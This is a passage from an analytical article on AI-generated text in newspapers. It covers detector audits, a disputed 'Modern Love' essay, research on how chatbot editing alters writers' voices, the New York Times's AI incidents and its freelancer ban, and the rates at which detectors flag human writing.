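These disagreements would hardly change the overall share of AI text. GPTZero's 10 in 500 would add about 1.8 percentage points across the whole news set, and its 108 in 500 would remove about 1.1, because human-written articles are much more common. The two programs could therefore report similar shares of AI text while disagreeing about many of the articles, which is a problem for the author of a flagged article but not for someone estimating how much AI text newspapers print.

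The test also left out mixed articles, which make up more than four-fifths of the opinion pieces Pangram flagged at the three national papers. GPTZero therefore provides no check on most of those pieces.

A correct "mixed" label also doesn't always mean that the author used a chatbot to write, because some AI text appears in quotations. Among articles with at least one long quotation, Pangram labelled a quotation as AI text in 23.9 percent of the flagged articles and 3.4 percent of those it labelled human-written. These quotations can be as short as 50 words, and Pangram is less reliable on short texts. One such quotation in the *Calexico Chronicle*, about a grant for planting trees at schools, probably came from an official. The flagged pieces from the Times include a therapist's essay about how well ChatGPT works. An essay like that may well quote the chatbot's replies, which a detector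 would correctly label as AI text.

Russell and colleagues write that including an article as an example doesn't imply misconduct by its author, because Pangram makes some mistakes and nobody can tell from a mixed text what the AI did. In one list of flagged op-eds, they give the authors' occupations instead of their names and include only pieces that versions 2 and 3.2 of Pangram labeled the same way.

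### Counts from 2026

The researchers keep a public dashboard of their results. According to AI News Audit's *Updates* (2026), they added articles up to 12 June 2026, bringing the opinion set to 53,138 pieces, and ran everything through Pangram 3.3. The announcement doesn't give a new overall share. Any change in the share may be partly due to the software, because Pangram changed what its scores measure in version 3.

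A newer count suggests that AI text has become more common on the opinion pages. In August 2026, Semafor ran a month of guest pieces from the three papers through Pangram. Of 310 pieces, Pangram labelled 10 as AI and found AI text in parts of another 40, so it flagged 16 percent in all. Of the 50 flagged pieces, 12 were in the Times, 17 in the Post and 21 in the Journal.

This 16 percent isn't directly comparable with the audit's 4.56 percent from a year earlier. The audit counted all opinion pieces, including those by staff columnists, who rarely get flagged, while Semafor counted only guest pieces. Pangram had also changed in the meantime. AI use likely did increase, given how steeply the audit's own figures were rising, but these two numbers don't show by how much. Semafor's reporter, Reed Albergotti, was surprised that the 16 percent share was so low.

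Landymore asked why news outlets should escape what was already happening in scientific journals. Newspapers did have a smaller share of AI text than the web as a whole. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. At that rate, it would have been around 15 percent in the summer of 2025, when Pangram flagged 9.1 percent of newspaper articles. The web figure includes many pages from before chatbots, so the difference for new writing was probably larger. In July 2026, Pew Research Center found signs of AI in 35 percent of pages dated after ChatGPT's release.

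### Whether "extensive" is the right word

Landymore's article doesn't cover Gilgan's essay, because its data end in September 2025. Earlier "Modern Love" columns probably aren't among the opinion pieces either, since the column comes from the Style section. The dashboard's 2026 update covers the month her essay appeared, but its opinion set may leave out the column for the same reason. The audit is relevant to her case mainly because she was an outside contributor. Pangram found most of the AI text at these papers in pieces by guest authors, so it wasn't far-fetched to suspect one of them of using AI, but that isn't evidence of who wrote a particular essay.

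Landymore's own claim holds up well. False positives at the 2022 rate can't explain why the flagged share of Times opinion pieces rose from roughly zero to 2.6 percent. The Times very likely printed some AI-generated wording during those years, whether or not its editors knew.

The headline doesn't follow from the audit's figures. The Times supplied about a quarter of the audit's opinion pieces. If that share held for 2025, then 2.6 percent is about 50 of some 2,000 pieces in eight and a half months. If the labels also split as they did across the three papers that summer, Pangram labeled only about seven of the 50 AI-generated and the rest mixed. Landymore's text correctly describes the flagged articles as "partially or fully" AI-generated, but the headline leaves out "partially". "Extensive" would fairly describe AI use at Boone Newsmedia's papers, where Pangram flagged more than one article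 in six.

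## April 2026: the author's own account and the comparison with a human editor

On 9 April 2026, two and a half weeks after Tuch's post, Futurism published an interview in which Gilgan told Dupré how she had written the essay. Gilgan lives in Saskatchewan, doesn't use X, and learned of the accusation only when journalists began asking her about it. She said she wasn't very worried, because "AI wasn't used to generate that content." She gave much more detail in the interview than in her statement to The Atlantic, and at one point she seems to have conceded more.

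### From a failed memoir to a newspaper essay

About fifteen years ago, Gilgan tried to write a memoir about losing custody of her son. She gave up because it was full of self-pity and "histrionic emotional grandeur". A few years ago she returned to the story as a novel, which gave her more freedom, and she finished a first draft about a year before the interview. The essay came out of that draft. She hoped that appearing in "Modern Love" would help her get the novel published, and she openly described the essay as marketing.

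By then she had been experimenting with chatbots for a year or more. She had no favorite and used whichever one was on the nearest screen, because she homeschools her children and laptops are always open around the house.

In this request, she asked a chatbot only for advice on how to get into the column. Instead of reading articles about what Jones looks for, she told it to take all the information it could find online and "boil this down for me".

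She also used chatbots as a "first reader" to get comments on her draft, running it through them repeatedly and asking questions about it. After one reply with advice to focus on a tight story arc, she started rewriting and moving things around. She asked whether she sounded too histrionic, and whether she was just making the case that her ex-husband was the only problem.

It is less clear whether the chatbots also reworded her sentences. She denied copying and pasting anything from them, but also said that AI had generated content "no more so than an editor would". An editor, she said, will rewrite a sentence or two, shift the wording and use some synonyms, but won't come up with a whole new sentence. "And it was the same with this," she added. Taken literally, this means that chatbots rephrased some of her sentences and she used the results, though she may have been speaking loosely.

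Gilgan denied having a chatbot write whole passages. She said that AI had given her no "new ideas" and that she hoped never to get lazy enough to hand the writing over to it. Dupré's article quotes no drafts or chat logs, so this denial rests on her word.

### The case for her comparison

Gilgan's defense is better than some of her critics allowed. Few published essays are entirely one person's work. Jones edits the pieces he accepts, and nobody thinks less of the contributors for it. Many writers also show drafts to friends, teachers or paid editors before submitting them. Gilgan took questions about the essay to her Alcoholics Anonymous sponsor, and she said that using a chatbot was almost like having her sponsor available on her phone at all times. If the sponsor had told her that the story needed a tighter arc, the advice and the work of acting on it would have been the same, and nobody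 would have called the sponsor a co-author.

One can extend this argument to rewording. Suppose an editor and a chatbot would both change "I was very angry" to "I was furious". Readers get the same sentence either way, so anyone who objects only to the chatbot's edit must be objecting to something other than the words. A chatbot is also free or cheap, and most of the people who send essays to "Modern Love" probably can't afford an editor.

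But the defense depends on how much the chatbots changed. Gilgan compared them to an editor who rephrases "a sentence or two". If Pangram's score of more than 60 percent is even roughly right, it suggests much more rewording than that, and someone who reworded half of an essay would be closer to a ghostwriter than an editor. Readers also understand that newspapers have editors, and the paper can see what its editors changed, but Gilgan doesn't say in the interview whether she told Jones about the chatbots.

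Gilgan also compared AI to a thesaurus, or to using a typewriter instead of a computer. Dupré objected that neither can write or transform a text. Gilgan replied that AI can't replace a human editor, which is slightly at odds with her argument that it did an editor's job.

### Writing for one editor's taste

Defector's critic responded to the interview within days. The critic argued that a human editor changes a piece according to her own thoughts about what would make it stronger or more vivid, while a chatbot follows patterns in other people's writing. Gilgan had asked specifically for the patterns that appeal to Jones, so the critic concluded that she had used AI to make her essay less original and to game a system. The critic thought this was not very different from telling a chatbot to write her story as though Jones had written it.

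This is a reasonable description of her first request. She wanted to get published and asked what gets published. If thousands of contributors ask the same few chatbots that question, the column will probably receive more similar essays. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) offers some evidence that a writer's aim affects this similarity. In one experiment, 400 people wrote a short pitch for a camera, and half of them were given an AI assistant. Some participants could earn a bonus for originality, others for meeting a standard of quality. Among those with AI, the group rewarded for originality wrote more varied pitches on six of seven measures. A smaller experiment with short stories found a similar effect, but it wasn't statistically significant.

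However, writers have always studied editors' tastes. If aiming at what Jones likes is corrupt, so is reading fifty of his columns and taking notes, and the objection has little to do with AI. The critic also discusses only part of what Gilgan did. She also asked whether she sounded histrionic, which was a question about this particular essay and the fault that had ruined her memoir.

The critic also says, in parentheses, that an AI can't have any ideas about what makes writing better. That claim needs an argument, because chatbots do give useful comments. *Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025) took 326 very short stories and made damaged copies, for example by deleting a sentence or swapping two. Eight language models commented on the damaged and undamaged versions, and people judged 1,920 of the comments. Most were specific, and following them would usually have improved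 the story. But the models often missed a story's biggest problem and mentioned a smaller one. They were also too generous. About half the stories that even the most discerning model called perfect were damaged, compared with three-quarters of all the stories.

Those models are older than the ones available to Gilgan, and newer ones may well be better at assessing writing. The weakness that Rashkin and colleagues found would still matter to an essayist, who can fix every small fault a chatbot mentions and be left with the large one. An essay can also keep a large fault after a human editor has worked on it. Livingstone thought that the essay Jones published hurried past its most important moment.

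The weakest step in the critic's argument is the last one, where the critic equates asking for advice with having a chatbot write the essay. A person who takes advice still has to compose the sentences, and the dispute is over whether Gilgan did. The critic doubted her account, but the argument is meant to hold even if that account is true.

### Finding the story through revision

Livingstone's objection concerns the effect on the writer. She cites the memoirist Melissa Febos, who argues that people's first versions of their own stories are simplistic and cast them in a role they wish they had played. Writers reach a truer version by revising, which is uncomfortable. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, Livingstone herself began an essay about an abortion she had as a teenager, intending to say that she had no regrets. As she wrote, the memory became tangled up with her later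 fertility treatment and her joy in motherhood. She still didn't regret the abortion, but the essay took her months and was no longer the simple statement she had planned. She says AI would have helped her polish the planned version.

An experiment supports her view of how AI revises. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had people and copies of GPT-4 Turbo write very short stories in relay. One contributor planned the story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. The researchers used a second AI model to classify what each contributor did to the characters and events. In the all-human chains, 14.3 percent of these operations removed something from the story and 7.6 percent transformed it. In the all-AI chains, 44 percent were paraphrases and 9.9 percent were elaborations. The AI mostly kept the story it received and changed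 the phrasing.

Readers rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, with an average of 5.10 out of 7 compared with 4.35, though the AI stories were much more alike. In another version of the experiment, AI planned, drafted and reviewed the story, but people revised it. This made the stories more varied but lowered their creativity ratings. This version is the closest to Gilgan's account. She says that a chatbot commented and she did the rewriting, but that she also wrote the draft.

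The participants were strangers revising one another's fiction, so none of them could have discovered anything about their own past. The experiment supports Livingstone's description of AI revision but can't show what a memoirist loses by using it.

Livingstone also assumes that Gilgan avoided the hard work, but she wrote before the interview and couldn't have known about the abandoned memoir or the novel. Gilgan had been returning to this material for about fifteen years, and she says the chatbots' comments led to more rewriting. She may have made her discoveries before she started the essay.

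The interview supports Livingstone on another point. She had suspected that Gilgan turned to AI at the moments of greatest discomfort, and Gilgan told Dupré that she used it to stay "rational and unemotional about a really emotional topic". The restraint that Livingstone found evasive was apparently deliberate. A human reader of the failed memoir might also have recommended restraint, but chatbots helped Gilgan apply it, and the essay may have ended up too restrained.

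### What AI rewording does to a voice

Landymore offered no evidence that people pick up a chatbot's style by using it, but Gilgan had briefly wondered whether AI had changed her voice. She reread her earlier pieces and decided it hadn't. She said that her writing had "matured" since she was first published in 2017 and that people were simply reacting to a technically proficient writer.

When a chatbot does the rewording, the change in style is large and predictable. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, a genre close to Gilgan's. He measured 13 features of style, such as word length and the use of contractions. All three models shifted each feature in the same direction, with average shifts of 0.60 to 1.45 standard deviations depending on the model. The rewritten stories had fewer first-person pronouns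 and contractions and a more varied vocabulary. Their narrators also said less about events and causes, and did more looking back and generalizing. Telling the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32 percent smaller but didn't alter their direction.

Livingstone's complaint that Gilgan describes her recovery in general terms fits this pattern, but the repeated "I" and the contraction "didn't" in Tuch's excerpt do not. The excerpt is too short to be conclusive, and van Nuenen's models rewrote whole stories, which is more than Gilgan says she asked for.

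*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her comparison with an editor. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. A human expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same comments to three small commercial models. Even when asked for only minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any type of word by less than 5 percent.

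Some of the models' edits also changed the meaning. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages didn't outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to say that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, so it no longer supported the student's conclusion.

These results are evidence against the claim that a chatbot that rewords a text does no more than an editor. They don't refute it, because Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with authors revising their own work, and professional editors may change more than authors do. Gilgan could also have asked about single sentences and rejected most of the suggestions.

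She might not have noticed the effect, though. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, asked 81 people to edit AI drafts of things like wedding vows and apologies until they sounded like themselves. The participants also wrote other pieces unaided. Their editing moved the drafts towards their own style by 0.55 standard deviations, as measured by a program that compares authors' styles, but the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to the participants' unaided writing, by 1.43 standard deviations. Yet the participants rated the edited drafts about as representative of their style as their unaided pieces (a difference of 0.01).

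The program may have underestimated how well people recovered their own style, because the edited and unaided pieces were on different subjects. The participants also started from complete AI drafts, which Gilgan says she never did. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on her impression that her voice stayed the same, even if she is sincere.

### If she pasted nothing

Even if Gilgan's denial is true and she never pasted a chatbot's words into the essay, AI could have affected her wording, because people pick up phrases from what they read. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) tested this with 47 people who read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen. For the analytical task, the suggestion was a complete answer. People who saw it wrote responses that resembled it more than other people's did,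 by 0.90 standard deviations in vocabulary, 0.69 in structure and 0.95 in sentiment.

For the creative task, the suggestion was a list of key points with a proposed structure. The effect on vocabulary was only 0.16 standard deviations and could easily have been chance. Only sentiment shifted clearly, by 0.70. It seems an outline can influence the tone of a piece without supplying much of its wording. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, the groups were small, and the researchers describe their tests as exploratory.

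Two larger experiments also suggest that people who take little text from AI keep most of their own style. In Jo and Raghavan's short-story experiment, 200 people wrote stories, and half of them had an AI assistant. The researchers measured how many ten-word sequences in each story had first appeared in the assistant's replies. Heavy copiers' stories were more alike than those of people working alone. Participants who copied little wrote stories about as varied as the unaided ones, although they had consulted the assistant nearly three times on average. The results for the camera pitches were less clear, partly because even the lighter copiers used a lot of AI text.

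Abdulhai and colleagues ran a similar trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to a chatbot. Heavy users felt that their essays were much less in their own voice than the control group did, a difference of about 1.4 standard deviations when calculated from the published test. The 28 who used the chatbot lightly or not at all gave answers similar to the control group's, and their essays were also similar when the researchers plotted them by meaning. But "lightly" is a loose category that includes anyone who generated less than 40 percent of the text.

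In both experiments, people chose how much AI text to use. Those who used little may already have had stronger styles or firmer opinions, so the results don't prove that using less AI text protects a writer's voice.

There is less evidence for Landymore's idea that a chatbot's style stays with people when they write without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a detector found AI text in essays that students wrote with access to AI, but not in those the same students wrote without it a week later. Contrary to several earlier studies, the study also found no sign that AI had made the essays more alike. But a single session is a weak test of what might happen to someone who has used chatbots for a year or two.

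If Gilgan read only the chatbots' comments and then wrote every sentence herself, her wording should have remained mostly her own, even if the chatbots influenced her tone and structure. It would then be surprising for Pangram to attribute more than 60 percent of the essay to AI, unless the detector was wrong, Jones's editing skewed the result, or Gilgan had absorbed the chatbots' style after all. If the chatbots also showed her new versions of her sentences, she could have written something very similar without pasting anything or realizing how similar it was. That would make the score easier to explain, and her remark about editors who rephrase things makes this the more likely of the two possibilities.

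Gilgan's older work could help decide between them, because her first published pieces appeared about five years before ChatGPT. If those pieces have the same clipped contrasts and groups of three as the "Modern Love" essay, her claim that she simply writes this way becomes much more believable. If they don't, the change could still come from Jones's editing or from years of practice, but AI rewording would be harder to dismiss.

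## March to May 2026: further cases at the Times and the ban for freelancers

We can check Gilgan's account against the Times's rules without settling how much of the wording was hers. When the Times published her essay in November 2025, its public rules allowed generative AI within limits. It later dropped a book reviewer over AI and corrected an article by one of its bureau chiefs. By May 2026, it was telling freelancers not to put their work into a chatbot at all.

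### The rules when the essay ran

The Times adopted principles for generative AI in March 2024 that covered both the newsroom and the opinion section, according to InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*. Any use had to begin with facts that the paper's journalists had vetted, and editors had to review the result. The ethics handbook also required human oversight, and disclosure of "substantial use". The handbook sentences that Dupré quoted in March 2026 don't define "substantial".

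Staff had more detailed guidance. In February 2025 the Times gave them AI training, a list of dos and don'ts and a set of approved tools, including its own tool, Echo, according to Semafor's *New York Times goes all-in on internal AI tools* (2025). TechSpot reported that journalists could use AI to suggest edits, tighten paragraphs and brainstorm headlines, but not to draft or significantly revise an article. The Times also warned them about unapproved models and about entering copyrighted or confidential material, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*.

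Gilgan wasn't on staff, but the handbook probably applied to her too. In May 2026 Susan Wessling, the paper's standards editor, reminded freelancers that their contracts oblige them to follow its ethics policy, which has a chapter on outside contributors. Pugliese reproduces her email in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. Before chatbots reached the newsroom, an earlier standards editor told freelancers that the paper expected them to meet staff standards "as far as possible", according to Splinter's *The New York Times Demands Its Freelancers Follow Its Bad Social Media Policy*.

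It is unclear whether freelancers already had a separate AI policy in November 2025. Wessling called her email a "periodic reminder" and described the policy as "formalized", so some version of it probably existed before May, but she didn't say when the paper wrote it. The earliest clear sign of a stricter standard is from 30 March 2026, when the Times publicly called a freelancer's reliance on AI a violation.

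### Alex Preston's book review

The freelancer was Alex Preston, who has written six books. On 6 January the Times published his review of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's *Watching Over Her*. In late March a reader told the paper that the review resembled the Guardian's review of the same book. Preston admitted to the editors that he had used an AI tool, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*. The editors then added a note to the review explaining that the tool had put material from the Guardian into Preston's draft and that he had failed to find and remove it. Lee's *A clear violation* reproduces the note.

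Preston had written six reviews for the Times since 2021, and a spokesperson said he would not write any more. He told the paper he hadn't used AI in the others, and the editors found no problems in them.

TheWrap reports that he told the Times he had used the tool to help draft the review, but in an email to TheWrap he said he had used an "A.I. editing tool improperly on a draft I had written". If the second account is right, he used AI in much the way that Gilgan says she did for her essay, except that the tool added another critic's language. That is a problem for her comparison between a chatbot and an editor, because few human editors would insert a rival paper's phrases into a writer's copy without telling him.

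The Times's explanation is also relevant to her case. The editors wrote in their note that Preston's "reliance on A.I." and his use of another writer's work "are a clear violation" of the paper's standards. Taken literally, this means that relying on AI would have been wrong even if he had copied nobody. The spokesperson's statement to TheWrap is more ambiguous, because it uses a singular verb for the two faults together and so could refer only to the combination.

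The handbook sentences Dupré quoted don't forbid reliance on AI. The Times may already have had a stricter rule for freelancers in March, or the editors may have used "reliance" to mean using AI without checking or disclosing it.

### A quotation that Pierre Poilievre never gave

On 14 April the Times published an online article about Mark Carney, Canada's Liberal prime minister, who had secured a majority with the help of politicians who switched parties. Matina Stevis-Gridneff, the paper's Canada bureau chief, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling the defectors from his party "turncoats" and telling them to resign their seats. She attributed the remark to a speech in March.

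Poilievre had not said this. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) reports that a reader named Iris searched his March speeches for the quotation and asked Stevis-Gridneff about it on Bluesky the day after the article appeared. The article also ran in print on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 17 days after publishing it online, and replaced the quotation with a milder remark from a speech in April.

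The correction described the false quotation as an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views and added that the reporter "should have checked" it. A spokesperson told Cyca that Stevis-Gridneff had used AI to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with what looked like quotations transcribed from it. The spokesperson said the correction was late because the reporter didn't use Bluesky regularly. The spokesperson wouldn't name the tool or say whether Times articles may contain AI-generated text if somebody has checked it.

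By this account, Stevis-Gridneff used AI for research and not to write or edit her article. The error was still serious, because readers expect words in quotation marks to be what the person actually said. It was also easy to avoid, since the tool had supplied a link to the video.

### How the paper treated the three writers

The Times added a note to Preston's review and publicly ended his work for the paper. It corrected Stevis-Gridneff's article and announced no penalty. In Gilgan's case, it gave Dupré a general statement about human journalism. Dupré mentions neither an editors' note on the essay nor a sanction in her interview with Gilgan or in her article about the freelancer policy a month later. This is only indirect evidence that the essay had no note, and the paper could have added one since then.

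Cyca thinks Preston and Stevis-Gridneff were treated differently because of their status. She argues that freelancers are disposable, and that dropping one lets a newspaper appear strict without looking hard at its own practices. A bureau chief has more power and sets an example for other journalists. Cyca also recalls Jayson Blair, who left the Times in 2003 after regularly inventing details in his reporting.

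The comparison with Blair is too harsh, because he knew he was making things up, while Stevis-Gridneff apparently believed the quotation was real. But Cyca makes a good case about the unequal treatment. Preston and Stevis-Gridneff both failed to check what a tool had given them, and a false quotation from a party leader is at least as serious as borrowed phrases in a book review. Other employers have been stricter with staff. Ars Technica fired a writer for a similar error, according to Dupré's *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers*. The Times may have disciplined Stevis-Gridneff privately, since she told Cyca that she wasn't at liberty to discuss the incident.

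A likely reason Gilgan was treated differently from Preston is that nobody had shown her essay to contain copied or false material. Status doesn't explain the difference, since both were outside contributors. Editors knew how to handle plagiarism and invented quotations long before chatbots existed, but they had no such precedent for an essay whose author may have accepted too much help with the wording.

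### The union's complaint about the rules for staff

The Times Guild represents about 1,500 of the paper's employees. Their contract expired on 28 February 2026, and AI was already one of the disputes delaying a new one. In February, management linked its AI offer to language on disability accommodations, a move the Guild described as holding the accommodations "hostage", according to TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks*.

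On 7 April, three members of the Guild's AI subcommittee told the paper's leaders in a letter that its AI standards were "woefully inadequate". They cited Preston's review and argued that readers lose trust whenever the paper publishes AI-generated work, even by accident. Their main complaint, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Guild Slams Paper's AI Policies as 'Woefully Inadequate'*, was that vague guidelines leave individual writers and editors with responsibilities that belong to the company. They said management told staff to use AI "ethically" but gave them little idea of what that meant. They also said it told staff to use AI "transparently", yet often failed to disclose how AI was used in articles and sometimes credited it with work that Guild members had done. The letter didn't identify the articles.

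The Guild wanted clearer disclosure, protections concerning AI in performance reviews, and control over the use of journalists' names and likenesses, according to Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"*. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) reports that the Guild also wanted a share of licensing revenue and the right of reporters to remove their bylines if someone used AI in their articles without their knowledge.

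Marc Lacey, a managing editor, answered in a letter to staff on the same day. He agreed that the paper needed strong standards, but he didn't want to put prohibitions into a multi-year contract while the technology was changing so quickly. Management had already offered to promise not to make digital replicas of journalists without their consent. Isaac Aronow, who co-wrote the letter Lacey was answering, told CJR that management had rejected or altered most of the Guild's AI proposals on 27 April, including one that required human oversight of any use of AI.

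The handbook already requires human oversight, so the disagreement was about who could enforce the rule. Editors can change the handbook on their own, but if the rule were in the contract, the union could take a breach to arbitration. Axios notes that Politico's journalists had won an arbitration case over AI tools the year before. Lacey's argument for flexibility is a good reason to keep lists of permitted products out of a contract, but a weaker reason to leave out human oversight, since that rule would also cover future tools.

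The two sides' public positions were no closer by the autumn. At a rally in May, the Guild's unit chair, Jim Luttrell, told Fox News that management agreed with the union about the protections but wouldn't put them in a contract. A Times spokesperson replied that the Guild hadn't responded to the company's wage proposals in 225 days. On 17 September, Guild members handed out fliers to guests arriving at the paper's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). AI and health care costs were still obstacles to a deal on 26 September (Phillips, 2026, *Picket Sign of the Week*), and no deal had been reported by early December.

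### What the freelancer policy forbids

The Guild bargains for employees, so the Times could set its rules for freelancers without those negotiations. On 12 May, Wessling emailed all the freelancers in the paper's database. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) found the timing strange, because a staff journalist had made the paper's latest AI error. A spokesperson told CJR that the email was unrelated to recent events.

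Like the column's submission rules, the email barred freelancers from submitting anything that generative AI had produced or changed, or that they had put into such a tool. It also barred them from giving these tools any material intended for their Times work, whether draft or published, or anyone else's copyrighted material. The mention of copyright suggests that the paper wanted to keep text away from AI companies as well as keep AI-generated wording out of its pages.

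According to Dupré, the full policy forbids freelancers from using AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. It covers chatbots, image generators and AI search products such as Google's AI Overviews. Freelancers may still use AI for "high-level" brainstorming if they enter none of their material. With written permission, they may also use AI tools to report on the tools themselves.

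Pugliese concluded that freelancers now had to follow the same rules as staff for far less money. Wessling's email encourages that reading because it repeats the old line about holding outside contributors to staff standards as far as possible. But the Times told Dupré that in-house journalists have "separate guidelines" and approved tools. If the 2025 guidance still applies, staff reporters can have AI tighten a paragraph, but freelancers can't use it even to correct a comma.

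In the Poilievre case, the Times faulted Stevis-Gridneff for not checking what the tool returned. A freelancer who submitted the same quotation would have broken the ban on AI-generated content even after checking it carefully.

### Gilgan's conduct under each set of rules

The table shows how the rules apply to what Gilgan told The Atlantic and Dupré, and to the copying she denies. The staff guidance never covered her, but it shows what the Times would have let an employee do with an approved tool.

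| What Gilgan described | Ethics handbook, 2025 | Staff guidance, 2025 | Freelancer policy, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking what the column's editor looks for | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Running drafts through chatbots for comments | Allowed; disclose if "substantial" | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Asking whether the essay sounded histrionic | Allowed; disclose if "substantial" | Allowed | Forbidden if the chatbot saw her text |
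| Getting help to keep a paragraph on topic | Allowed; disclose if "substantial" | Allowed | Forbidden if the chatbot saw her text |
| Having a sentence or two rephrased | Allowed; disclose if "substantial" | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Pasting in whole passages, which she denies | Disclose if "substantial" | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only her request for advice about the column might be acceptable under the freelancer policy. She could have made it without entering any of her essay, and it could count as high-level brainstorming. But she wanted help with a particular piece, and the policy also forbids using AI to "guide" one's writing, so an editor could reasonably decide either way.

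By her own description, she repeatedly ran the draft through chatbots, which is a clear breach of the new policy whatever she did with their advice. Nobody would need to interpret Pangram's score to establish this.

Gilgan decided what to do with the chatbots' replies and Jones edited the result, so the essay did have human oversight, although Jones may not have known that AI was used. Under the handbook, readers should have been told about the AI use if it was "substantial". A few comments and a rephrased sentence or two could easily be called minor, but if more than half the wording came from a machine, the use was substantial by any ordinary standard.

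The handbook refers to substantial *use* of AI, which doesn't have to mean that AI generated much of the wording. Gilgan consulted several chatbots and repeatedly ran her drafts through them. That could count as substantial use even if she wrote every sentence herself, but an essayist who thought of chatbots as something like a thesaurus might never have seen it that way.

So her account describes a breach of the May 2026 policy but doesn't establish a breach of the handbook. She may have broken another rule, because the ban in the column's submission rules and the standard the editors applied to Preston could both date from before she submitted the essay. Without those dates, it would be unfair to accuse her of ignoring a ban.

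### Whether a total ban makes sense

The ban is easier for contributors to understand than the handbook, whose term "substantial use" is open to dispute. Few people could read Wessling's email and think they were allowed to paste a draft into an AI tool.

Preston's case is also a good reason to include AI editing in the ban. By his own account, he started with a draft he had written, wanted only to have it edited, and published another critic's language under his name. The experiments on AI rewording found that models can change a text's style, and sometimes its meaning, even when asked for minimal edits. Preston didn't notice such changes, and a rule that only required writers to check the results would depend on them doing so.

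Defector's critic has a more personal objection to chatbots, comparing writing with one to having a garbage disposal help you eat dinner, because the machine does the chewing and you miss the flavor and the nourishment. This loss to the writer may be a good reason for an essayist to avoid chatbots, but a newspaper needs a reason that concerns its readers or its reputation, such as the expectation that a personal essay is in its author's own words.

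The Times has sensible reasons to be stricter with freelancers than with staff, but they don't justify all of the difference. It can train its employees and choose their tools, but it can't see what a contributor does on a laptop at home. It also has less control over where a draft goes once a freelancer enters it into a consumer chatbot. Yet staff had training and written guidance for more than a year before the Poilievre error, the only one of the three cases in which anyone showed that the paper had printed something false.

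The ban is hard to enforce, especially where it goes furthest beyond the older rules. An editor might notice machine wording, or a detector might flag it. But if a writer asks a chatbot whether her fourth paragraph is dull and then rewrites it herself, the published essay needn't show any trace of the exchange, and the Times would find out only if she told someone. The ban would keep honest contributors from getting comments that might have improved their work, without stopping dishonest ones. Suspicious text also continued to appear after the email. Semafor's check of guest pieces in August flagged 12 in the Times, though some of those may be false positives.

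The ban also makes it riskier for freelancers to disclose that they used AI. Under the handbook, a contributor could tell an editor about using a chatbot, and they could decide together what readers should know. Telling the editor now means admitting to breaking the new policy, which could cost the contributor future work. Most of what the public knows about how Gilgan wrote her essay comes from what she told journalists, and a freelancer in her position today would have good reason not to answer their questions.

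The Times could instead forbid AI wording but allow AI comments on a draft, if contributors told their editor and kept their drafts and chat logs. When a reader complained, editors could then check those records, which would be better evidence than a detector score. The rule would revive arguments about when a comment becomes a rewrite, and contributors would still be sending unpublished drafts to AI companies. But it would be closer to what the paper allowed its own staff in 2025.

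## July to November 2026: how far a detector's verdict can be trusted

Tuch accused Gilgan because of how a passage sounded, and other people ran detectors afterwards. By the summer of 2026, an accusation could just as easily start with a detector. CJR reported in August that Pangram's partnership with Substack let readers scan posts for AI text. Pangram had also made a deal with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, and was working with PubShield, which scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism. The Times's ban for freelancers made detectors more tempting, because an editor who suspects a breach often has only the text to go on. Much of the argument was now about whether the percentages detectors gave were accurate.

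### How often Pangram flags human writing

Like the newspaper audit, other studies have measured false positives on writing too old to contain AI text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, collected 1,992 passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés, and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models each wrote a counterpart of similar content and length to every passage. The researchers ran all the texts through Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an older open-source program.

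On medium and long passages, Pangram made almost no errors of either kind. Jabarian and Imas also measured the chance that a random AI passage gets a higher score than a random human one, which doesn't depend on where a company sets its cut-off. A perfect detector would reach 1, and guessing would give 0.5. Pangram's lowest figure for any genre or model was 0.9979, and GPTZero's was 0.96. When the researchers allowed at most five false positives per 1,000 human texts, only Pangram could meet the limit without getting worse at finding AI text.

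Visokay and colleagues tested a newer version, Pangram 4, for their October 2026 study of AI text on the web. They randomly chose 670 pages from each of 30 web crawls from 2019 to 2021. Pangram 4 flagged 2 of these 20,100 pages, or 0.01 percent, even though the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as flags. An open-source model from the same company flagged 1,593, or almost 8 percent. Any result quoted from "Pangram" should therefore include the program and version.

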